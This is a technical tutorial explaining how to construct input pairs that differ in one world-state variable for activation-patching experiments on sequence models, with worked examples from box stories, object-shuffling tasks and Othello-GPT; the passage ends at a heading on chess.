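# Building pairs of inputs that differ in one world-state variable, for transplant experiments on sequence models

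## What does a transplant between two inputs test?

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a sequence, such as the words of a story or the moves of a board game, and predicts what comes next. Many such sequences describe a changing world. For example, a character in a story might put an apple into a box, or a chess move might take a pawn off the board. A transplant experiment can test whether a model keeps an internal record of that world and uses it to make predictions. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that describe slightly different worlds, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the prediction changes as the copied fact would require. Most papers call this technique activation patching or an interchange intervention.

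The difference between the two inputs determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Transplanting activity from a run on "The Louvre is in" helps locate the part of the model that processes the landmark. Transplanting activity from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language of the text. If the second prompt changed both landmark and language, the experiment could not show which change produced an effect. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) likewise treats the second input, which it calls the counterfactual input, as largely defining the task.

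### Tokens, layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words; Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. An activation, in the simplest case, is the vector at one layer and one token position. The activations at one position, followed from the first layer to the last, form the residual stream at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one step of it as

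$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the stream once attention has added its part. Each layer adds to what is already there. The attention term brings in information from other positions, while the MLP term (a multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each position on its own. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the top-scoring token is its answer.

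### Why a probe is not enough

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, distinguish the world, the data that describes it and the network's internal state. Researchers connect the internal state to the world by training a probe, a small and often linear classifier, to predict some fact about the world from the model's activations. If a probe can predict which box holds the apple, the activations contain that information, but later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may respond to something that often accompanies the fact rather than to the fact itself.

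A probe can recover information from a model's activations that the model makes little use of in its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues split a model's activations into thousands of component directions and deleted small groups of them. Deleting directions that mattered to a truth probe but ranked low for the model's own output flipped its true-or-false answer on 6% of statements. Deleting directions that mattered to both flipped up to 27%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

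Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to world states in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave language models stories about objects in seven boxes, with sentences that put objects in, remove them or move them. Probes could detect whether an object had been removed, and did so more accurately at the token for the box number than at the token for the object. Yet when the researchers erased the signal at the box number, CodeLlama-13B still left the removed object out of its answer. Erasing it at the object token, in early layers, brought the object back. Choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy would therefore have led to the wrong token. Probes can also miss tokens that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, describes middle-layer tokens that change the count when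 patched, although probes recover little from them.

### The transplant and its predicted answer

The *base input* is the input whose run the researcher alters. The *source input* is the one that supplies the activity. The *site* is the place where the replacement happens: the activation at one layer and position, several such activations, the output of a single attention head, or a subspace, meaning a set of directions within an activation. The *transplant* itself needs three runs. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activations at the site, then runs it on the base and notes the ordinary answer. In the third run the model reads the base again, but the researcher overwrites the site with the saved values and lets the remaining computation continue. If $M$ is the model, $b$ the base, $s$ the source, $Z$ the site and $Z(s)$ the values at the site in the source run, the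 answer of the third run is

$$M_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$$

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, use the same formula in a slightly longer notation.

A changed answer shows only that the site affects the output. To test a particular variable, the researcher needs to know beforehand which answer should appear. A small causal model of the task can provide this answer. It consists of a few variables, each with a rule that computes it from others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Its causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and an output that compares the two.

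Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches, the second does not, and the answer is "false". Suppose the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, and the answer is again "false". If the first variable takes its value from the source and the second keeps its value from the base, neither pair counts as matching, and the output becomes "true". This is the *predicted answer*, the output the causal model gives when one variable has its source value and everything else stays as in the base. Neither input produces "true" by itself, so a network that outputs it after a transplant is hard to explain without some internal counterpart of the first variable.

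*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. With $H$ for the causal model, $V$ for the variable and $N$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,M_{Z \leftarrow Z(s_i)}(b_i) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s_i)}(b_i)\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The score depends heavily on how the researcher draws the pairs. In the shapes task, with three possible shapes, a base and a source drawn at random agree on the first variable in five cases out of nine. The predicted answer is then the base's own answer, so in a network that solves the task, a site that carries nothing at all would score about 56%. Tao and colleagues avoid this by choosing only pairs whose predicted answer differs from the base's. The name itself is not stable either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*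 (2026), interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gives the source's answer, a definition under which the correct "true" in the example above would count as a failure.

### An example with two boxes

The base text is:

> Box A holds the apple. Box B holds the key. Box A holds the

The source text is:

> Box A holds the coin. Box B holds the key. Box A holds the

The world has two variables, and the last, unfinished sentence asks about one of them.

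| World-state variable | Base | Source | Differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Box A holds | apple | coin | **yes** |
| What Box B holds | key | key | no |

(A list by object would show two differences, because the coin replaces the apple. Variables often depend on each other in this way.) The causal model's only rule is that the answer is whatever the named box holds. The sequence model should answer "apple" on the base input and "coin" on the source input. If the site carries the contents of Box A, the transplanted run should also answer "coin", even though its input text mentions only an apple and a key. In this pair, the predicted answer is also the source's answer, so transplanting the finished answer instead of the box's contents would give the same result.

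Suppose that every word and every full stop is one token. The two texts then line up position by position and differ only at the fifth, which is "apple" in one and "coin" in the other. In language models of this kind, a causal mask lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions, as Lincroft and colleagues explain. The activations at the first four positions are therefore identical in the two runs at every layer, so a transplant there cannot have any effect.

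The runs can differ from the fifth position on, even at words that the texts share. The activation at "key", for example, may differ because attention has brought in information about the coin. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the fifth position, so a transplant there is equivalent to changing the word in the text, and the altered run becomes the source run. After the last layer, the activation at the final "the" already determines the answer. Tao and colleagues leave that layer out because a transplant there only swaps the output. The informative sites are between these two extremes. By repeating the transplant at each layer and position, a researcher can follow the difference from the changed word to the end of the text.

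### The two directions of patching

Many papers label one input "clean", because the model shows the behaviour of interest on it, and the other "corrupted", because it has been changed to remove that behaviour. Activations can be copied in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, which they call denoising, tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one, or noising, tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. In the two-box pair, either text could be the clean one, and swapping base and source reverses the direction.

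Denoising and noising can identify different components. Suppose a model answers correctly only when components A and B both carry the right information, and the corrupted prompt spoils both. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run (denoising) doesn't bring back the correct answer, because B is still wrong. Spoiling A alone in the clean run (noising) breaks the answer, so only noising shows that A matters. If either component is enough by itself, only denoising shows that A matters, because restoring A brings back the correct answer while spoiling A does no harm.

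A transplant that restores an answer may also have carried something the model computed from the variable, at a site far from where it first recorded the variable. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of every earlier step. Running the transplant in both directions gives a stricter test. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) requires an effect in each direction, with the sign found on separate calibration questions and a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

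The vocabulary is often confusing. The corrupted prompt is the base in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) but the source in noising. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses the word "donor". "Causal tracing" sometimes means any copying from a clean run into a corrupted one and sometimes only a variant that corrupts the input with random noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term.

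| Work | Run that the researcher alters | Run that supplies the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | base | source |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | destination | source |
| Lincroft and colleagues | target | source |
| Tao and colleagues | intervened model | source model |
| *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* | target | donor |
| *When Models Decide and When They Bind* | corrupted or counterfactual | clean |

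### Three senses of "differ in one thing"

Two inputs can differ in one token, in one variable of the final world state, or in one event of the history that led to that state. The apple and coin texts differ in one token, one variable and one event, so they are a convenient but slightly misleading example.

Two inputs can differ in one token, one past fact or one variable of the final state, and a pair that meets one of these conditions may not meet the others. Inserting "Replace whatever Box A holds with a ring" before the last sentence of both texts leaves them differing in one token and one past fact, but both worlds now end with a ring in Box A and a key in Box B, so no variable of the final state differs. If we instead build the source by adding "Replace the apple with the coin" to the original base, the final states differ in one variable and the histories in one event, but the source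 is a sentence longer and its later tokens no longer line up with those of the base. Changing a single token can also change two variables. For example, "Put a ring into Box A" and "Put a ring into Box B" leave different contents in both boxes.

Which sense matters depends on what the model records, and a model may record events where the researcher expects states. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories in which a sentence says to remove an object from a box it isn't in. For example, a hat is in Box 3, and a later sentence says to remove the hat from Box 0, which changes nothing. CodeLlama-13B treated the object as gone from its real box in 84% of these stories, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. A researcher who compared only final states would count the story with and without that sentence as the same world, but a transplant between the two versions could well change the answer.

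The same experiments cast doubt on whether these models keep a running record of every box. At the last token before the answer, probes for the contents of the box being asked about were almost 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box held each mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, compared with roughly 12% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts only once the question names a box. If so, a researcher looking for the contents of Box B when the question is about Box A may find no single site that holds them.

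## Can a described world change in exactly one respect?

Suppose Box A holds an apple, Box B holds a key, and a character moves the apple to Box B. The number of facts that change depends on how we list them. If we list what each box holds, two facts change, because Box A loses an object and Box B gains one. If we list where each object is, only the apple's location changes.

| Variable | Before | After | Differs? |
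|---|---|---|---|
| What Box A holds | apple | nothing | **yes** |
| What Box B holds | key | key and apple | **yes** |
| Where the apple is | Box A | Box B | **yes** |
| Where the key is | Box B | Box B | no |

Replacing the apple with a coin, as in the earlier two-box pair, does the reverse. Removing the apple changes one entry in each list. Whether two inputs differ in exactly one variable therefore depends on which variables are chosen. Ordinary causal research has the same problem. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, points out that researchers who choose different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what in the same system, and he defends several criteria for choosing well.

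### Free and derived variables

A set of variables is *free* if every combination of their values describes a possible world. A variable is *derived* if its value follows from the values of others. When every object must be in exactly one box, the locations of the objects are free, because putting the apple in Box B places no limit on where the key can be. The contents of each box $k$ then follow from the locations:

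$$\mathrm{contents}(k) = \{\,o : \mathrm{location}(o) = k\,\}$$

If each object must be in exactly one box, the contents of one box depend on the contents of the other. With an apple, a key and two boxes, there are four options for each box (nothing, the apple, the key or both), which makes 16 combinations. Only four of these describe a possible world, because the other 12 put some object in both boxes or in neither. If each box instead holds exactly one object and a story may contain duplicates, such as two apples, the contents of each box can vary independently.

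Many other facts follow from the objects' locations, such as whether Box A is empty, how many objects Box B holds, and whether the apple and the key are together. Moving the apple changes all three. Rewording the description can't prevent this, so a site that responds to the move may encode any of these facts.

Changing a derived variable is also ambiguous, because there may be several ways to do it. The standard example is total cholesterol, which Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, treat as the sum of LDL and HDL. Nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, and an instruction to raise the total doesn't specify which kind should rise. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers tried to raise or lower the total through diet. Some found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease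 and others that it reduced it, because LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes from such cases that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause. The number of objects in Box B is similarly ambiguous in a transplant experiment, because a story can raise it by bringing in a coin or by moving the apple from Box A, and only moving the apple empties Box A.

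Beckers and colleagues also consider what happens when one of two linked variables changes while the other is held fixed. In their example, a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 degrees Celsius or above, and the current temperature is 35 degrees Celsius. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 while the Celsius variable stays at 35 leaves no consistent world, so every statement about what would happen to the patient is vacuously true. To get a real prediction, the researcher must first disconnect the Celsius variable from the rule that sets its value, so that it can change to 40 to match the Fahrenheit variable.

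Transplants can run into the same problem. Suppose the base is the story before the apple moves from Box A to Box B, and the source is the story after. A transplant that replaces only the contents of Box B leaves an apple in both boxes, while one that replaces the apple's location puts it in Box B alone. Both predict "key and apple" for a question about Box B, but they predict different answers about Box A. A neural network need not enforce the rule that an object is in one place, so its activations could well combine into the impossible version. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand whether the causal model's variables are box contents or object locations, and a question about Box A can help distinguish the two.

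Changes also spread over time. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web-browsing model had chosen from its list of options and let it continue. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study concludes that swapping activations from the second step onwards would be meaningless, because the two runs are by then in different parts of the website. Othello has a milder version of the problem, since one move places a disc and flips others.

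### Shuffling a row of objects

Worlds made of abstract symbols avoid some of these difficulties. Their rules are exact, every sequence of symbols can be legal, and the researcher decides what comes after the change. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on a world that contains only a row of objects. Each token rearranges the row. For example, the token 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects. Applying 42315 and then 12534 turns ABCDE into DBAEC. After every token, the model has to predict the current arrangement. The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 tokens for rows of three objects and another million for rows of five.

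The actions in this world are free, because any token can follow any other. The arrangement after each token is derived:

$$s_t = a_0 a_1 \cdots a_t$$

Li and colleagues made each pair by replacing only the first action of a clean sequence $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_t$, which gave the corrupted sequence $a_0', a_1, \ldots, a_t$. The two inputs differ in one token and one event, but the state differs after every action. Each rearrangement can be undone, so if both sequences ever reached the same arrangement at the same step, undoing the shared actions would show that $a_0$ and $a_0'$ were the same.

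In a row of objects, no object can change place unless another does, so the smallest possible difference between two arrangements is a swap of two objects. A swap always changes an arrangement's *parity*, which is whether the number of swaps needed to reach it from the starting row is even or odd. Two different arrangements with the same parity differ in the places of at least three objects, so a researcher cannot both limit the difference to two objects and keep the parity fixed.

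The transplant in this study, *prefix patching*, is a form of denoising. It copies clean activations into the corrupted run at one layer, for all positions from the first up to some position $t$. The study measures how far the prediction moves back towards the clean answer:

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

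Here LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value near 1 means the transplant restored the clean answer, and a value near 0 means it had no effect.

The length of the prefix that must be restored at each layer suggests how the model calculates its answer. Some of the trained models behaved as if they combined neighbouring actions in blocks that double in length at each layer, which Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm. Given eight actions, an ideal version combines pairs by the end of the first layer, groups of four by the end of the second and all eight by the end of the third. After the second layer, the activation at the fourth position holds the combined effect of the first four actions. Restoring only the first three positions at that layer therefore has no effect, but restoring the first four brings back the clean answer. The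 activation at the last position holds the combined effect of the last four actions, which is the same in both runs. A researcher who looked for the current arrangement at the last position would find no difference to transplant, although the two worlds have differed since the first token.

Other models calculated the parity separately in early layers and worked out the rest of the arrangement block by block. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model updated the arrangement one action at a time or calculated all of it in a fixed number of layers. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the version with separate parity. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two.

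Li and colleagues separated pairs whose final arrangements had the same parity from pairs with opposite parity. Associative models gave the same patching pattern for both kinds of pair, but models with separate parity did not, because changing one action sometimes changed two things that these models calculate separately and sometimes only one. On same-parity pairs, their pattern matched that of the associative models. On opposite-parity pairs, restoring a prefix after the early layers left the answer with the wrong parity, because later positions had already received the corrupted value. Averaging all the pairs produces a middle region of partial restoration, which a researcher could mistake for a site that holds a weak record of the arrangement.

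### Changing one coordinate out of three

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, built pairs that come closer to isolating one part of a state. Their world has three integer coordinates, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which all start at zero, and four tokens. The token $a$ adds one to $X$, and $a^{-1}$ subtracts one. The token $b$ adds one to $Y$ and adds the current $X$ to $Z$, and $b^{-1}$ subtracts the same amounts.

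| Token | Change in X | Change in Y | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a^{-1}$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | +1 | +X |
| $b^{-1}$ | 0 | −1 | −X |

The first two coordinates are counts, but $Z$ depends on order. The sequence $aab$ ends at (2, 1, 2), while $baa$ ends at (2, 1, 0). Zhang and Li trained three small transformers to predict all three coordinates after each token. The models got all three right about 98% of the time at positions 17 to 100.

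For each pair, the researchers picked position 32 or 64 and changed the token just before it from $a$ to $a^{-1}$, or vice versa. This shifts $X$ by plus or minus 2. It leaves $Y$ and $Z$ unchanged at that moment, because neither token affects them and no $b$ has yet used the altered count. The token at the chosen position and all later tokens also stay the same.

Suppose the base stands at (5, 1, 5) after this step and the source at (3, 1, 5). If the next token is $b$, the base moves to (5, 2, 10) and the source to (3, 2, 8), so they now differ in $Z$ as well. Another $b$ takes them to (5, 3, 15) and (3, 3, 11). In general, if $\delta$ is the initial difference in $X$, and $v_i$ is 1 for $b$, −1 for its inverse and 0 for the other tokens, the difference in $Z$ at a later position $t$ is

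$$\Delta Z_t = \delta \sum_{i=j}^{t} v_i$$

where $j$ is the chosen position. The two worlds differ in exactly one coordinate for a single step. The experiment makes use of what happens next, since a model that uses $X$ to update $Z$ should pass the difference on.

Zhang and Li tested all three models on 6,144 distinct pairs, in three rounds of 2,048. In the third attention layer, they replaced the keys and values at the chosen position. The keys determine how strongly other positions attend to this one, and the values supply the information those positions receive. They then compared the resulting change in the predicted $Z$ with the change that the token at the chosen position should cause.

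| Model | Average change in predicted Z, as a share of the expected change | Predictions that moved by exactly the expected 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 83% |
| Second | 64% | 27% |
| Third | 81% | 61% |

The predictions for $X$ and $Y$ stayed the same in every case, even though the pairs were built to vary $X$. The transplant seems to have carried something that affects $Z$ without replacing the model's whole record of $X$. The expected change also equals the contribution of one token. If the transplant had permanently replaced the count, each later $b$ would have added to the difference.

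Zhang and Li also tried to isolate the contribution to $Z$. They fitted a direction for it in the output of the second layer's MLP and transferred only the part of the activation along that direction. The predicted $Z$ moved by at most 0.02% of the expected amount. They warn that the full keys and values can contain other features, so the larger effect is not specific evidence for the contribution, and that even a transfer along the fitted direction may disturb other information. Matching the coordinates of the world does not match everything that a model records about the text. For example, the activation at the chosen position may also record the preceding token, which differs in every pair. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) similarly warns that replacing a whole activation may transfer the stage a calculation has reached along with its content.

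In another experiment, Zhang and Li let the histories differ and matched only the later tokens. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single state forward, to track even-parity rearrangements of five objects. Partway through training, the networks tracked the places of only two objects, which leaves three possible arrangements, and they predicted the right one about a third of the time. The researchers took 2,000 pairs of sequences that disagreed about the two tracked places, transplanted part of the state at position 50 from the source into the base, and then fed in the base's remaining tokens. Depending on the network and the stage of training, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions put the two objects where the base's remaining tokens would move them from their places in the source's state.

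The choice of variable mattered here too. A researcher who treated the full arrangement as the variable would probably have scored the same transplant as a failure in about two-thirds of cases, because the networks had not yet learned to distinguish the remaining arrangements.

### Working backwards from a target

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) avoid impossible combinations by choosing the combined world first. Their networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Each position is a variable whose value is the symbol at that position. These variables can vary independently, since any symbol can stand next to any other.

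The construction starts from a random target sequence, the output that the transplant should produce. The researchers select each position for transplanting with probability one half. They then make the base and the source from copies of the target, putting random symbols at the selected positions in the base and at all the other positions in the source. In their example, the target is "b d a c" and the selected positions are the first and third.

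| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | b | d | a | c |
| Base | X | **d** | Y | **c** |
| Source | **b** | 4 | **a** | 1 |

If the transplant takes positions 1 and 3 from the source and keeps positions 2 and 4 from the base, the network should output "b d a c". As in the shapes task, neither input gives that answer by itself. The target is also an ordinary input, so the researcher can run the network on it without any intervention and check that it gives the right answer. If it does, a failed transplant can't be explained by the combined world being too strange for the network to handle. The base and the source differ at almost every position, as they do in the stories where Tang and colleagues replaced every object with a new one, so a well-defined prediction does not require a single difference.

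Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation of a network's final state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions to find where the network stores the symbol at each position. They then repeated the analysis with each pair of neighbouring symbols as a variable. Neighbouring pairs share a symbol, so these variables can no longer change independently. If the first pair becomes "b 4" while the second stays "d a", the second position must hold both "4" and "d". Changing one symbol in the middle of a sequence therefore changes two variables. The researchers changed one symbol at a time, replaced both affected pairs together, and required the symbols on either side to match in the base and the source.

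| Size of the network's state | Correct output, one variable per symbol | Correct output, one variable per neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

All of these networks repeated at least 97% of sequences correctly without any intervention. A researcher who tested only single symbols in the 256-dimensional network would have concluded that it had no separate record of each position that a transplant could change. But when the variables were neighbouring pairs, the transplant almost always worked. In the smallest networks, neither choice of variable worked well. Csordás and colleagues had more success there with an intervention that assumed the network stores each position at a different scale, which reached 87% in the 64-dimensional network.

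Working backwards guarantees a possible target, but the random replacements must also leave the base and the source possible. That is easy when each variable can be set independently of the others. In the row of shuffled objects, putting a random object in one place would usually create a duplicate, so a researcher would have to randomise the actions and work out the arrangements from them. The selected variables are then events in the history, and the transplant tests a record of those events. In a board game, even the actions can't be set independently, because an early move determines which later moves are legal.

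## How are pairs made from board games?

The rules of a board game determine the board after every move and the legal next moves, so a researcher can work out the predicted answer exactly. Changing one square without altering the rest of the game is much harder. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random but legal Othello moves. Its input is a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It never receives the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move is illegal only 0.01% of the time.

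Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Those enemy discs then change colour.

### A pair from the first move

In the usual set-up, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on d5 and e4. Suppose Black opens with d3 in the base and with c4 in the source. The move d3 traps White's disc on d4 against d5, and c4 traps the same disc against e4, so both moves turn d4 black.

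| Square | After d3 | After c4 | Differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | black | empty | **yes** |
| c4 | empty | black | **yes** |
| d4 | black | black | no |
| d5 and e4 | black | black | no |
| e5 | white | white | no |

Othello-GPT's games start from a mirrored set-up, where the openings C5 and D6 share a flipped disc in the same way. Two squares is the smallest difference possible here, because two games of equal length have the same number of discs if nobody passes, so a disc missing from one square must be on another. Such boards can differ in a single square only if that square holds a black disc in one game and a white disc in the other.

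This pair has two defects. The last token differs, so a transplant at the last position may carry the name of the move instead of a record of the board. White's legal replies are also c3, c5 and e3 in both games, so a network that predicts legal moves should give the same answer whether or not the transplant works.

Both defects disappear if White replies with c3 in each game. That move turns d4 white again, and the boards still differ only at d3 and c4. The last token is now the same, and Black's legal moves are different:

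| Moves so far | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| d3, c3 | b3, c4, e6, f5 |
| c4, c3 | c2, d3, e6, f5 |

If the transplanted activation encodes the source's board, the network should switch from predicting b3 and c4 to predicting c2 and d3. The histories also differ in their first move, and the activation at the last position may encode that too.

Adding the reply to only one of the games would be a mistake. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for "black", "white" or "empty" never exceeded 75%. An extra move passes the turn to the other player, so it swaps "mine" and "yours" for every disc it doesn't flip.

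| Square | After d3, White to move | After d3 and c3, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | empty | white, yours |
| d3, d5 and e4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| d4 | black, yours | white, yours |
| e5 | white, mine | white, yours |

The two boards differ at c3 and d4 by colour, but at c3, d3, d5, e4 and e5 by the values that the network appears to use. The flipped disc on d4 is the only one that keeps its value. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by replacing a move instead of adding one, or by adding an even number of moves.

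### Editing the board without a source game

Li and colleagues did not use a second game at all. They trained a nonlinear probe to read each square from the network's activations, chose a square, and adjusted the activation until the probe reported a different disc there. If $x$ is the activation, $p$ the probe, $B'$ the desired board and $\alpha$ the size of each step, the adjustment is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(x), B'\big)$$

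where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. They edited only the last position, but did so in every layer from the fourth to the last. The activations at earlier moves still describe the original game, and attention can bring that information back. In one game, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's old colour, and only repeated edits made the change last. In their later paper on world models, Li and colleagues note that editing a single layer also works, but less often.

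An edit can produce a board that no game could reach. Suppose Black opens with d3 and the researcher changes d4 back to white. No legal first move produces this board, because Black must flip a disc. The prediction is still clear, because the rules would now allow White to play c5, d2, d6, e3 or f4. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

The error count for an edit compares the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of top predictions from the network. It adds the number of illegal moves among those predictions to the number of legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 errors means about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

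Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation in each layer, which let them erase discs as well as flip them.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
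| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Unreachable boards are the harder test, because the network can't have memorised which moves follow them. The edits work on these boards too, which is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board to choose moves. But the probe determines what each edit changes, and there is no real game to compare against to see what else would have changed.

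Nanda and colleagues found that the network also records which discs the latest move flipped. They picked one of these discs at random and subtracted the direction for "flipped" from the activation. This reduced errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing a disc's colour doesn't necessarily update this record of the flip.

Matched games are fairly easy to produce. For a separate analysis, Nanda and colleagues collected 4,569 partial games that contain a particular move, such as A4, and made a second set by replacing that move with another while keeping every game legal. They used the two sets to compare how strongly each attention head signals that A4 is empty, but did not transplant anything between them.

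### Two possible next moves

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared boards that both come from legal play. They stopped a game at some point and made two boards from two possible next moves. The openings d3 and c4 would make such a pair. They then ran the network on one game and pushed its activation at a single layer towards the other game's board.

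To measure the effect, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's scores for all possible moves in the edited run and its scores in the other game. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. They also measured the similarity before the edit, which matters because two boards may already allow much the same moves, as they do after d3 and c4.

Across 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no apparent effect on the prediction, although the linear probe's accuracy there was 99.5%, as high as in any other layer. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board by those layers. A probe could also read the board from a one-layer version of the network, which played legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing that board did not change the network's predictions in the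 expected way.

Hazineh and colleagues' weaker results late in the game are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it has a shortcut for crowded boards. Yet when they edited single squares in 1,000 endgames, the average error was only 0.112. The results may differ because Nanda and colleagues repeated each single-square edit across layers, while Hazineh and colleagues changed the whole board at one layer.

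This experiment uses two games but transfers only the board between them, rather than copying activations directly. A linear probe decodes a board from the activations, and a learned inverse of the probe converts the desired board back into an activation. Information that the probe doesn't decode, such as the order of the moves, is therefore not carried over from the other game. This removes one confound, but the rebuilt activation may also lack something that later layers need.

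### The same moves under different rules

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves determines the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained transformers on games with different rules, so the same moves can produce different boards. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If Black traps three white discs in a row, the standard rules turn all three black, while the variant leaves the middle one white. The same list of moves then gives two boards that differ in one square.

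Both worlds have the same text, so no pair of inputs can isolate the difference in rules. Chawla and colleagues edited the model's activations instead. They considered only moves that are legal under one set of rules but not the other, and measured the share of the probability on these moves that went to moves legal in the standard game. That share was 0.48 before any edit. It rose to 0.68 when they pushed a few components towards the standard rules, and fell to 0.01 when they pushed them towards the variant. The same edit to another attention head in the same layer had no effect.

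In a related test, an edit in the fifth layer made the network favour the variant's moves but barely changed a probe's reading of the variant's board. The network's record of which rules apply seems to be partly separate from its record of the board. So if the network has learned several sets of rules, two games may differ in both the position and the rules it infers from them.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on both standard Othello and a version with a scrambled vocabulary, which describes the same boards but gives every square a different token from its standard one. Applying a single fixed rotation to the activations from a standard game produced near-perfect predictions in the scrambled vocabulary at every layer except the eighth.

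### Choosing a small but important change in chess

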